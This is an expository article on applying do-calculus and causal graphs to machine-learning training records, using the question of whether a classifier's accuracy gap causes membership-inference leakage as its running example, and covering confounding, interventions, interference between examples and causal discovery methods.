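# Estimating the causal effects of machine-learning training choices with do-calculus when experiments are not feasible

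## Questions about changing a training variable

Do-calculus is a set of three rules for predicting what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value, using records from times when nobody did so. The rules work on a causal graph, a diagram of which variables may directly cause which. Sometimes they turn the question into a formula that a researcher can compute from the records. When they can't, the researcher needs stronger assumptions or an experiment. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method in the 1990s, with examples from farming and medicine. People who train machine-learning models ask questions of the same form, such as whether a classifier would leak less about its training data if its accuracy gap were smaller.

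A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for instance photographs by the object in them. Its accuracy gap is its accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data, so a model that labels 99% of its training photographs correctly and 75% of new ones has a gap of 24 points. Researchers usually measure how much a model leaks about its training data with a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given example was in that data. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical attack, which computes a score for the example, such as how well the model predicts it, and classifies the example as a member if the score passes a threshold. Blind guessing is right half the time on an even mix of members and non-members, so accuracy well above 50% means the model leaks.

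Existing results seem to answer the question. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, attacked image classifiers they had trained in many different ways, and found that attack accuracy correlated strongly with the gap. One of their better attacks was right 66% of the time against a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 82% of the time against the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. When they mislabelled a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, which leads a network to memorise more, the attack's accuracy rose to 87%. Accuracy also rose during training, again in line with the gap.

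But none of these comparisons changed the gap alone. Chen and colleagues changed the dataset, the labels or the length of training, and the gap and the leak changed together. Going from ten classes to a hundred may widen the gap, but it also gives the attacker more output probabilities to use. When Chen and colleagues switched CIFAR-100 to its coarser class labels, attacks did worse, which they attribute to the attacker having fewer output probabilities.

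Model size may also be a confounder. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*, trained networks of two architectures, with varying numbers of parameters, on CIFAR-10 and plotted attack accuracy against the generalization gap. Larger gaps went with more successful attacks overall, but the points formed a cluster for each architecture, and within each cluster larger gaps went with less successful attacks. A larger network may overfit more and, separately, have more room to store individual examples. If size explains the whole pattern, shrinking the gap without changing the size would not make attacks less successful. Eliminating the gap would not guarantee safety either, since Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, point to evidence that even models that do not overfit can leak a small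 subset of their training data.

### Why an experiment may be infeasible

The direct way to answer a question about changing a training variable is an intervention, which means setting the variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. The unit of such an experiment is the training run, which is one execution of a training procedure, with its settings, data, random seed and resulting model. A researcher would assign the variable's value at random across many runs and compare the results.

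The training runs often cost too much. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million of its roughly $5 billion in 2024 research compute on the final training runs for its released models. An experiment needs at least two runs, and usually far more. According to Even and colleagues, the standard way to evaluate a membership inference attack is to retrain the model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without a given example. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now make design decisions at a scale where they can train the model only once. Small stand-in models are cheaper, but the researcher has to assume that the effect carries over to full scale. König and colleagues list several cases where predictions from small models failed once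 the training recipe changed.

Nobody can set the accuracy gap directly, whatever the budget, because it results from the developer's choices of how many parameters to use, how much data to train on and when to stop. Baluta and colleagues point out that setting it directly would require already knowing the distribution of the data, which training is meant to learn. Any practical method of narrowing the gap, such as stopping early, also changes other properties of the model that may matter to an attacker.

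In other cases the researcher has only the finished model. An outside auditor cannot intervene in a company's training without its cooperation, and cannot repeat the training if the company withholds the data or the algorithm. König and colleagues add that companies routinely keep even the parameter counts of proprietary models secret, and that many models with downloadable weights come without a description of their pretraining data.

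When experiments are not feasible, researchers have to use observational data, meaning records in which no experimenter set the variable of interest for the purpose of the study. Examples include a laboratory's log of past runs and a public leaderboard. Records from a planned experiment can also count. If a team trains fifty networks of deliberately chosen sizes, its records are experimental with respect to size but observational with respect to the gap.

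### Observing and intervening

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013), a conference paper from 1994, illustrates the problem with a barometer. A low reading is good evidence of a coming storm, but if someone tampers with the barometer to produce the same reading, it is no longer evidence about the weather. Ordinary conditional probability has only one expression for both cases, P(storm | reading = x). Pearl therefore used a second expression, P(storm | do(reading = x)), for when someone forces the reading.

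In training, the observational and causal answers can differ enough to reverse a trend. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, using a setting small enough to get both answers. They generated artificial languages from probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that move between states at random and emit a symbol at each step. They then trained small language models on the output to learn how the number of times a symbol occurs in the training text affects how well a model predicts it. They got the observational answer by sampling 952 random automata and using whatever count each text happened to contain. They got the causal answer by altering the sampling for 97 of these automata so that each text contained a set number of occurrences, whichever automaton produced it.

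Under intervention, the models' error on the symbol fell as the number of occurrences grew, as expected. In the observational data, the error rose until around 250 occurrences and then fell, so someone relying on those data would conclude that a few more examples make a model worse. The error rose at first because automata that naturally produce few occurrences of a symbol are also easier to learn. Similarly, classifiers with small accuracy gaps may be unusual in other ways, such as being small.

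### Causal graphs and paths

A causal graph expresses such suspicions in a form we can calculate with. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that A may directly cause B. A is then a parent of B, and any variable you can reach from A by following arrows is a descendant of A. The arrows never form a cycle. Pearl (1995) says in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* that the substantive assumptions are in the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow rules out a direct effect, while including one still allows the effect to be zero.

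One graph that Baluta and colleagues use for the leakage question has four variables: model size, training-set size, accuracy gap and attack accuracy. Model size and training-set size each have arrows to both the gap and attack accuracy. A fifth arrow, from the gap to attack accuracy, represents the effect in question. The gap is the treatment (the variable whose change is under study), and attack accuracy is the outcome.

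A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Both model size and training-set size are confounders in this graph. According to König and colleagues, calendar time is a confounder in comparisons of published language models, because newer models have both newer architectures and training data that more closely resemble the benchmark tasks. A better score therefore need not come from the architecture. A mediator is a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. If the question were about the effect of model size on leakage, the gap would be a mediator. A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it on a given path. The gap is a collider on the path from model size to training-set size. The gap can be a confounder, a mediator or a collider, depending on the question and the path.

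A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Paths are built from three shapes, which behave differently when a researcher holds the middle variable fixed by looking only at runs where it has the same value.

| Shape | Training example | Middle variable left alone | Middle variable held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | model size → accuracy gap → attack accuracy | association | none along this path |
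| Fork | accuracy gap ← model size → attack accuracy | association | none along this path |
| Collider | model size → accuracy gap ← training-set size | none along this path | association |

The chain and the fork are fairly intuitive. If all the networks are the same size, size cannot explain why some have both a wide gap and a bad leak. The collider is less intuitive. Suppose that larger models have wider gaps, that more data narrows them, and that a team picked model size and data quantity independently. Among the runs with a gap of 10 points, a large model probably had a lot of data, since otherwise its gap would have been wider, and a small model probably had little. Size and data quantity are therefore correlated within this group, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause.

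Pearl's d-separation criterion extends this to whole graphs. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or if it contains a collider and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution the graph can generate.

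In the four-variable graph, every path between model size and training-set size contains a collider, so the two are independent unless a researcher holds another variable fixed. Suppose a researcher collects only models on which an attack succeeded. Attack accuracy is a collider between the two sizes, so selecting on it opens a path between them. It is also a descendant of the gap, so the selection opens the path through the gap as well. The collected models will probably show a link between model size and training-set size that developers' choices did not create.

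### The do-operator

The notation do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x rather than observing that value. On the graph, the do-operator deletes every arrow into X and leaves all other arrows in place. This follows from treating each variable as the output of its own mechanism, a function of its parents and a random disturbance. Setting X replaces only X's mechanism with a constant. For example, setting a barometer's reading by hand removes the arrow from air pressure to the reading but leaves the arrow from air pressure to the storm.

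For the leakage question, do(gap = g) deletes the arrows from model size and training-set size to the gap, which removes both forks. Any remaining association between the gap and attack accuracy comes through the arrow between them, and this is the effect we want to estimate.

The same operation has an algebraic form. In a causal graph without hidden common causes, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

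P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

After the intervention, the factor for X drops out, since its parents no longer have any influence on it:

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ), over all variables except X, with X = x

Any combination of values in which X differs from x gets probability zero. This formula, called the truncated factorisation, is equivalent to dividing the original joint probability by P(x | parents of X), whereas ordinary conditioning divides it by P(x).

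Write s for model size, n for training-set size, g for the gap and l for attack accuracy. The original product is P(s) P(n) P(g | s, n) P(l | g, s, n). Deleting the third factor and summing over s and n gives

P(l | do(g)) = Σ P(l | g, s, n) P(s) P(n)

whereas conditioning gives

P(l | g) = Σ P(l | g, s, n) P(s, n | g)

Conditioning and intervening differ only in how they weight the runs. Conditioning weights runs by how common their sizes are among models with gap g, whereas intervening uses how common those sizes are among all runs. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues derive the same contrast for their automata, showing that conditioning on a count over-represents the automata that tend to produce it and that intervening restores the original mix.

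Intervening on some variables gives the same result as conditioning on them. Model size, for example, has no parents in this graph, so there are no arrows to delete, and P(l | do(s)) equals P(l | s). That holds only if the graph is right. If a laboratory gives its largest models the cleanest data, model size and data quality have a common cause that the graph leaves out, perhaps the laboratory's budget.

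The truncated factorisation also requires records of every parent of X. When one is missing, the researcher cannot compute the sum directly, but can use the three rules of do-calculus to look for another way to calculate the effect. These rules appear in the 1994 conference paper, but the longer 1995 article became the standard reference. It opens with an example in which farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate against eelworms, partly based on last year's infestation, which nobody measured. Pearl acknowledges several predecessors. The geneticist Sewall Wright used structural equations in 1921, and the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed in 1960 that an intervention be represented by deleting equations from a model. James Robins in 1986, and Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines in 1993, gave formulas close to the truncated factorisation. The 1995 article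 uses the notation set(X = x), but the slightly older do notation eventually became standard.

### The average treatment effect

An intervention yields a whole distribution of outcomes. Researchers usually reduce it to the average treatment effect, the difference in expected outcome between two values to which the treatment might be set:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = a)] − E[Y | do(X = b)]

Invented figures show how much this can differ from the observed difference. The example has 100 runs, half with small models and half with large ones, and for simplicity, model size is the only confounder. Each cell gives mean attack accuracy.

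| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 0.55 (40 runs) | 0.60 (10 runs) |
| Large models | 0.75 (10 runs) | 0.80 (40 runs) |

The 50 runs with a narrow gap average 0.59 and the 50 with a wide gap average 0.76, a difference of 17 points. Most of this difference arises because the narrow-gap runs are mainly small models. The two model sizes are equally common among the 100 runs, so weighting them equally gives adjusted averages of 0.65 for a narrow gap and 0.70 for a wide one. The average treatment effect of widening the gap is therefore 5 points.

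Baluta and colleagues report a milder correction of the same kind in real records. Mean attack accuracy differed by 0.47 between runs with a gap of 0.007 and runs with a gap of 0.914. When they averaged over model size as just described, the estimated difference fell to 0.30. If size is the only confounder, reducing the gap would therefore reduce the leak, but by only about two-thirds as much as the raw comparison suggests.

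The effect is an average because no run takes both values of the variable. Even and colleagues point out that a training example was either in the training data or not, so its individual effect cannot be estimated, but the average effect over many examples can. An average also depends on the population it is taken over. König and colleagues define the effect for one specific training recipe, which is what a developer about to start a run wants to know. They warn that pooling records from different model families averages over effects that may differ considerably between families.

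## Choosing the variables, the unit of study and a meaningful intervention

A causal graph describes how variables affect each other within one unit, so a researcher has to decide what the unit is before drawing the graph. For the leakage question, the unit could be a training run, a single training example or a published model, and each choice leads to a different question.

| Unit | Question | Treatment | Main difficulty |
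|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Would attacks be less accurate if the gap were narrower? | accuracy gap | Nobody can set the gap directly |
| Training example | Would the attack give this example a lower score if the developer had left it out? | inclusion in the training data | Examples affect each other's scores |
| Published model | Would this company's model leak less if the company had used more data? | training-set size | Developers differ in ways that nobody recorded |

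The unit also determines which variables exist. Baluta and colleagues treat generalization measures as properties of a training procedure, averaged over the datasets it might receive. One of these, the variance of predictions, measures how much a model's outputs change when the same procedure trains on a different sample. A single trained model has no such variance, so the researcher has to group several runs with the same settings into one unit. If the units are instead examples within one run, the accuracy gap is the same for every example, so the study can't show what a different gap would do.

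The levels are connected because a run's attack accuracy summarises the attack's results on many examples. If an evaluator tests the attack on badly chosen examples, the error affects every study that uses attack accuracy as its outcome.

### Settings and results

A developer chooses some variables before training starts, such as model size and training-set size. Others result from training, such as loss, accuracy and the variance of predictions. Within a run, causal arrows can go from settings to results but not back. Across runs, results may also affect later settings, since a team that sees a wide gap in one run may choose a smaller model for the next.

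In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in a study of twelve methods for making classifiers fairer. They call metrics such as test accuracy "un-interventional" because a user cannot change them directly. The methods are settings. Where a method has no adjustable strength, Ji and colleagues vary the fraction of the training data it is applied to, from none to all. They vary these strengths to generate records, fit a graph to them, and estimate the effects of metrics on each other to explain why a method that improves one metric makes another worse.

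These two kinds of effect need different amounts of trust in the causal graph. A researcher can test the effect of a fairness method by applying it to half the data. But no experiment directly corresponds to an estimated effect of test accuracy, because no one can raise accuracy by five points without changing something else.

### What it means to set the accuracy gap

Baluta and colleagues ask what attack accuracy we should expect if the gap were 0.1 rather than zero. A developer could get a gap of 0.1 by stopping training early, collecting more data or using regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. These methods have different side effects. Stopping early means the model sees each example fewer times, more data reduces the influence of any one example, and some kinds of regularisation change the model's output probabilities.

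An intervention's side effects can matter more than its effect on the gap. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) tested label smoothing, which trains a network to give the wrong classes a little probability. It narrowed the gap but made an attack that relies on output probabilities up to 59% more successful on CIFAR-100. The attack's success increased most where the gap narrowed most. The suggested explanation is that the network overfits to the smoothed labels, so its outputs are smoother on training examples than on new ones, which the attack can detect. Early stopping weakened both attacks in the comparison, and stopping earlier weakened them more.

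Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, can have a similar side effect. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), training on shifted copies raised test accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7% and narrowed the gap. But an attack that queried the model with shifted copies became more successful, because the model had learned to recognise those copies too.

More recent results give more support to the idea that the generalization gap affects membership inference attacks. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, 2026) analysed over 1,000 models and found that augmentation and early stopping could reduce attack performance by a factor of up to 100. They conclude that generalization directly affects attacks, but they also credit the randomness that combined methods add to training, which could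 protect examples even if the gap did not narrow.

Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem for years, mainly using the example of obesity. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) object to studies that estimate the effect of body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared) on mortality without specifying how anyone would change it. They argue that such studies violate consistency, the condition that a person who happens to have a BMI of 20 has the same outcome as if someone had set it to 20. Exercise and liposuction might both bring a person's BMI to 20 but affect survival differently. An observational study doesn't record how each subject reached that BMI, so Hernán and Taubman consider the outcome under an assigned BMI of 20 too vague to estimate.

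Critics think this rules out too much. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* points out that high blood pressure and high cholesterol would no longer count as causes either, and epidemiologists could study only interventions. Defenders of the stricter view answer that an intervention has to be well defined, but humans need not be able to carry it out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, respond that this approach's notion of an intervention is itself unclear.

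Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that do(obesity = x) describes a hypothetical minimal change that sets obesity to x without altering any process that responds to obesity. It was never meant to describe a diet or an operation. Its effect is therefore a property of the model's equations. Pearl compares obesity to tyre pressure, which we can change only through the volume, temperature or amount of air, though we still talk easily about how pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

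For leakage, the equation for attack accuracy might be l = f(g, s, n, u), where g is the gap, s is model size and n is training-set size, as before, and u is everything else that affects l. Then do(g = 0.1) sets g to 0.1 and leaves f unchanged. Stopping after 20 passes through the data is a different intervention, do(passes = 20), which may affect l in ways other than through g. A graph that includes the number of passes can represent both interventions.

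Such an abstract effect can still be useful. In Pearl's example, researchers want to know the effect of smoking on cancer even if a government can change only cigarette advertising, because the biological effect carries over from one society to another and helps predict the results of many policies. Similarly, if the gap had no effect on leakage, a developer would know that a method can't reduce leakage by narrowing the gap, though it might still reduce it in another way.

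The analogy with tyre pressure is weaker, though, because a tyre wall responds to pressure, whatever caused it, while an attack responds to the model's outputs on particular examples. The gap only summarises how often those outputs are right, so two models with the same gap can give an attacker very different outputs, as the results on label smoothing suggest.

Reading the query as a statement about equations also makes it harder to test. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates this with an invented dialogue. One person claims that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. The other does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. The first replies that this was also an intervention on A, so it doesn't count. The paper proves that if an action counts as an intervention only when it makes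 the changes the model predicts, every model that fits the observational data passes every test. A researcher who estimates the effect of the gap should therefore say beforehand which actions would count as changing it.

*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a practical test from the obesity literature. If researchers randomly assign people to treatments that cause weight loss by different mechanisms, and health improves by a similar amount under each, it is more reasonable to credit the weight loss itself. A laboratory could run the same test by using early stopping, more data and regularisation separately to bring models to a gap of 0.1. Some attacks would probably fail the test, because the 2020 results show that label smoothing and early stopping can move an attack's success in opposite directions even though both narrow the gap.

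### Variables computed from other variables

Nobody can change the gap between training and test accuracy while holding both accuracies fixed. Ordinary causal models have no way to express this. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. A standard model lets us set all three variables at once, including to values that don't add up. The paper extends causal models with constraints that rule out such combinations.

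Intervening on the gap therefore means intervening on its components. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of such an aggregate is generally ambiguous unless we specify how the components change. Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra point of training accuracy raises attack accuracy by 0.5 points and each extra point of test accuracy lowers it by 0.1. A model with 99% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy has a gap of 24 points, which can be reduced to 10 in many ways. For example, lowering training accuracy to 85% would reduce attack accuracy by 7 points, while raising test accuracy to 89% would reduce it by only 1.4.

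| How the gap falls to 10 points | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Change in attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy falls | 85% | 75% | −7.0 points |
| Test accuracy rises | 99% | 89% | −1.4 points |
| Both change equally | 92% | 82% | −4.2 points |

In a linear model like this one, the effect of the gap is unique only if a point of training accuracy raises attack accuracy by exactly as much as a point of test accuracy lowers it. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) similarly proves that, if any combination of changes to the components is allowed, changing an average has a well-defined effect only when all the component effects are equal. Restricting the allowed changes, for instance to equal shifts in every component, also makes the effect well defined. For the gap, this would mean choosing one method, such as early stopping, and estimating the effect of narrowing the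 gap by that method.

One very simple attack does meet the condition. It guesses that an example is a member whenever the model labels it correctly. On an even mix of members and non-members its accuracy is

½ × training accuracy + ½ × (1 − test accuracy) = ½ + ½ × gap

so a gap of 24 points gives 62%, however the gap arose. But this relationship is arithmetic, and finding it in the records would tell us nothing new about why models leak. Berrie, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs (DAGs)*, call this kind of association tautological. It arises when researchers compare a variable with part of itself, or with another variable computed from the same parts.

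Berrie and colleagues recommend first drawing a graph with the computed variable and all its components, then explicitly choosing which to study. Keeping all of them in the analysis causes problems because most algorithms that fit graphs can't handle the exact relationship between a computed variable and its components. Studying training and test accuracy separately makes the intervention clearer, but it requires estimating more effects from the same number of runs. Accuracy is itself an average over examples, and *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) notes that interventions on averages are ambiguous for the same reason, so a researcher has to choose where to stop subdividing.

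Variables that measure shares of a fixed total need similar care. If a developer trains on a fixed amount of text, adding computer code means removing something else. The records can then show the effect of replacing news with code, or fiction with code, but not of adding code alone.

Adjustment can be impossible when the components of a composite variable take their values at different times. In Berrie and colleagues' example of BMI, people reach their adult height early but their weight keeps changing, and marital status may depend on height and also affect weight. Marital status would then be a mediator for height and a confounder for weight. Tokens per parameter, which measures how much text a language model trained on relative to its size, could have the same problem. The developer fixes the number of parameters at the start but may decide how long to train after seeing the early loss,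 which depends on the number of parameters.

### Interference between training examples

Including or excluding a training example is a much clearer intervention than changing the gap. But all the examples in a run shape the same weights, so including one photograph of a dog may change the model's output on another. When one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome, statisticians call it interference. It also occurs in vaccine trials, where vaccinating some people makes their unvaccinated neighbours safer.

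Without interference, the attack's score for example i would depend only on whether that example was included, written Yᵢ(aᵢ), where aᵢ is 1 if it was included and 0 if not. With interference, the score depends on the whole list of inclusions, Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ). Even and colleagues define the effect of including example i as the average change in its score when aᵢ switches from 0 to 1 and the other inclusions stay as they are. They use this definition to match three ways of evaluating a membership inference attack to familiar study designs.

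| Evaluation | What the evaluator does | Equivalent design |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-run | Trains a separate model for each example, including it or not by coin flip | Randomised trial |
| One-run | Trains one model, with a coin flip for each of many examples | Randomised trial with interference |
| Zero-run | Takes a finished model and compares known members with known non-members | Observational study with interference |

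In the multi-run and one-run designs, the estimate is the average score of the members minus the average score of the non-members. In the one-run design, interference makes the scores depend on each other, so a large number of examples doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. For attacks based on the model's loss, Even and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most of the order of

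1/√n + √n × α + √n × β

where n is the number of examples tested. Here α limits how much replacing one training example can change the expected loss on new data, and β limits how much it can change the loss on any other training example. The estimate becomes reliable as n grows if both shrink faster than 1/√n. A model that fits its training data perfectly has β = 0. The condition on α holds for some simple models, but isn't guaranteed for neural networks in general.

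Zero-run evaluations have a further problem, which is that members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to training. The members are often documents from before a language model's training cutoff and the non-members documents from after it, so an attack can succeed by recognising newer topics. To correct for this, Even and colleagues train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an example with features x is a member. The estimated effect is then

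(1/n₁) × [Σ Yᵢ over members − Σ Yᵢ π(xᵢ)/(1 − π(xᵢ)) over non-members]

where n₁ is the number of members. The weights give more influence to non-members that resemble members. An alternative is to predict from each member's features what score it would have received as a non-member. Combining the two methods gives an estimate that is consistent if either the classifier or the prediction model is correct. All these versions need overlap, meaning here that examples like each member could also have been non-members.

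The experiments measure attacks by AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the reference column, the non-members come from the same population as the members.

| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (ridge) regression on synthetic data | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.561 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
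| Fine-tuned language model, Pythia-70m | above 0.95 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

For CIFAR-10, Even and colleagues made 90% of the members clean images and 90% of the non-members noisy ones. The model had a higher loss on noisy images, so the attack seemed better than it was. They also fine-tuned Pythia-70m on titles of press statements from the Biden White House and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. The uncorrected attack could mostly tell the administrations apart. On the larger Pythia-12b, the correction removed most of the apparent leakage for collections of scientific papers and GitHub code, but changed little for Wikipedia.

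The correction depends on how well the classifier estimates π. In the synthetic experiment, using the true probabilities lowered the AUC to 0.562, almost exactly the reference value, while using the estimated ones left about a third of the bias. There is less evidence that interference is harmless. One-run and multi-run evaluations agreed closely, but Even and colleagues compared them only for linear regression. The reference values for the image classifier and Pythia-70m each come from a single trained model, so they can be used to check the correction for differences between members and non-members, but not to detect an error from interference.

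## Fitting the causal graph to training records

After choosing the variables, a researcher has to decide which arrows to draw between them. Some arrows follow from how the training pipeline works, such as the one from training accuracy to the accuracy gap. Others, such as the one from the gap to attack accuracy, are what the researcher is trying to find out. An algorithm can fit these uncertain arrows to the records. Etio, the tool that Baluta and colleagues built for the leakage question, does this with fairly standard methods.

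### The records and the rules

Etio starts from a table with one column per variable and one row per configuration, meaning one combination of settings. Each row averages several runs, since results also depend on the random seed and the sample of training data. Six rows from the leakage study look like this:

| Parameters in the network | Accuracy gap | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12,704 | 0.007 | 0.500 |
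| 84,542 | 0.104 | 0.564 |
| 101,632 | 0.102 | 0.632 |
| 203,264 | 0.102 | 0.633 |
| 9,835,146 | 0.109 | 0.567 |
| 9,881,316 | 0.914 | 0.880 |

The last two networks are almost the same size but have very different gaps, so the full table needs columns for other properties too.

The researcher also supplies lists of required and forbidden arrows. Model size is a setting, so the researcher forbids every arrow into it. Running an attack on a finished model doesn't change the model, so the researcher also forbids arrows out of attack accuracy. Required arrows mostly come from definitions, such as the arrows from training and test accuracy to the gap between them. Fitting the graph to the records can't change these rules, so they should be based on knowledge of the pipeline rather than a theory about leakage.

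### Scoring and searching

To compare graphs, the algorithm gives each variable an equation. In Etio, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus normally distributed noise:

Xᵢ = β₀ + Σ βⱼXⱼ + ε, summing over the parents Xⱼ of Xᵢ

The log-likelihood measures how well these equations fit the records when the weights take their best values. An extra arrow never lowers it, because the new weight can always be zero. Judged by log-likelihood alone, the best graph would connect everything. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) therefore subtracts a penalty for complexity:

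BIC = log L − (k/2) log n

Here L is the likelihood, k is the number of weights and other constants in the equations, and n is the number of rows. Higher values are better in this form, though some software reverses the sign.

With linear equations, adding an arrow from A to B raises the log-likelihood by −(n/2) log(1 − r²), where r is the partial correlation between A and B, the correlation that remains after accounting for B's other parents. The score subtracts a penalty of ½ log n for the arrow, so adding it improves the score only if |r| is above about 0.21 with 100 rows, or 0.08 with 1,000 rows. A table with few rows therefore tends to produce a graph with few arrows. This is a problem because the missing arrows are the graph's causal assumptions, and an arrow may be missing either because there is no effect or because the researcher trained only 100 configurations, too few to detect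 it.

Trying every graph becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, but ten allow more than 10¹⁸. Etio therefore uses hill climbing. It starts with only the required arrows and calculates how the score would change if it added, removed or reversed any one arrow that the rules neither require nor forbid. It makes the change that improves the score most, then repeats the process until no single change improves the score.

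In an invented example, 100 configurations give a correlation of 0.6 between model size and the gap, 0.5 between the gap and attack accuracy, and 0.3 between model size and attack accuracy. If the researcher forbids arrows into model size and out of attack accuracy, three arrows are possible. The table shows how adding each one changes the BIC.

| Arrow | At the start | After adding size → gap | After adding gap → attack accuracy |
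|---|---|---|---|
| size → gap | +20.0 | in the graph | in the graph |
| gap → attack accuracy | +12.1 | +12.1 | in the graph |
| size → attack accuracy | +2.4 | +2.4 | −2.3 |

The search ends with the graph size → gap → attack accuracy. At the start, a direct arrow from size to attack accuracy would have improved the score. Once the gap is a parent of attack accuracy, that arrow no longer improves it, because the path through the gap already accounts for the whole correlation between size and attack accuracy (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

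Hill climbing can get stuck at a graph that no single change improves even though a better one exists. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) reports that newer algorithms such as BOSS and FLOP, which search more broadly for a graph with a good BIC score, do substantially better than the classic greedy method.

Several graphs may also score almost equally well, especially when there are few rows. Etio deals with this by bootstrapping. It draws rows at random from the table, with replacement, to make many new tables, and fits a graph to each. Its confidence in an arrow is the share of these graphs that contain the arrow:

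confidence(A → B) = graphs containing A → B / all resampled graphs

Etio keeps the arrows above a threshold, which it sets by looking for the best split between confidences near zero and confidences near one.

Bootstrapping measures only how much the graph depends on which configurations happened to be in the table, so 95% confidence in an arrow from A to B does not mean a 95% chance that A causes B. If A and B have a common cause that nobody recorded, they will be correlated in nearly every resampled table, and the false arrow between them may get a confidence close to 100%.

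### Arrows that the records cannot orient

In the worked example, the rules decided which way the arrows point. Without them, the records could not have done so:

| Graph | Independence it implies | BIC compared with no arrows |
|---|---|---|
| size → gap → attack accuracy | size and attack accuracy, given the gap | +32.1 |
| size ← gap → attack accuracy | size and attack accuracy, given the gap | +32.1 |
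| size ← gap ← attack accuracy | size and attack accuracy, given the gap | +32.1 |
| size → gap ← attack accuracy | size and attack accuracy, but not given the gap | +27.4 |

Baluta and colleagues use two graphs to explain why their tool needs rules. Changing the model's size would change attack accuracy in size → gap → attack accuracy, but not in size ← gap → attack accuracy. Both graphs fit any set of records equally well, so collecting more records would not show which one is correct.

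Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. They connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents have no arrow between them. The graph in the bottom row has such a collider, so an algorithm can use the records to tell it apart from the others. Many algorithms report an equivalence class, drawing an arrowhead only where every graph in the class has one.

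A Markov equivalence class can contain many graphs, such as the 50 in the class of a 50-variable chain without colliders. When Kugler and colleagues generated 1,000 rows from such chains, the FLOP algorithm connected the right pairs of variables, but the directions it gave were guesses.

Background knowledge can settle many of these ties. Forbidding arrows into model size leaves only one of the three equivalent graphs in the table, so this rule orients both arrows. Larsen, Ekstrøm and Petersen (2025), in *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information*, extend the idea to tiers, where variables in a later tier cannot cause variables in an earlier one. Training records have natural tiers: settings, then results on the training data, then results on new data, then attack results. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024)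 found in simulations that using tiers from the start recovers more true arrows with almost no extra false ones. Tiers don't help with two variables in the same tier, such as training loss and training accuracy.

Another way to orient arrows is to assume more about the equations. If the noise is not normally distributed, for example, a linear equation in the true direction leaves errors that are independent of the cause, while the reverse equation does not. *FoundCause* (2026) presents a neural network trained on simulated systems to use such clues. On a benchmark of real pairs of variables with known causal directions, it identified the correct direction 76.5% of the time, or 68.4% with the benchmark's own weighting. Guessing would give 50%. Such methods can be fragile. Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Robustness of Algorithms for Causal Structure Learning to Hyperparameter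 Choice*, predicted each of two variables from the other and took the direction with the smaller error as causal. Changing the number of terms in the regressions reversed the inferred direction.

### What the fit assumes

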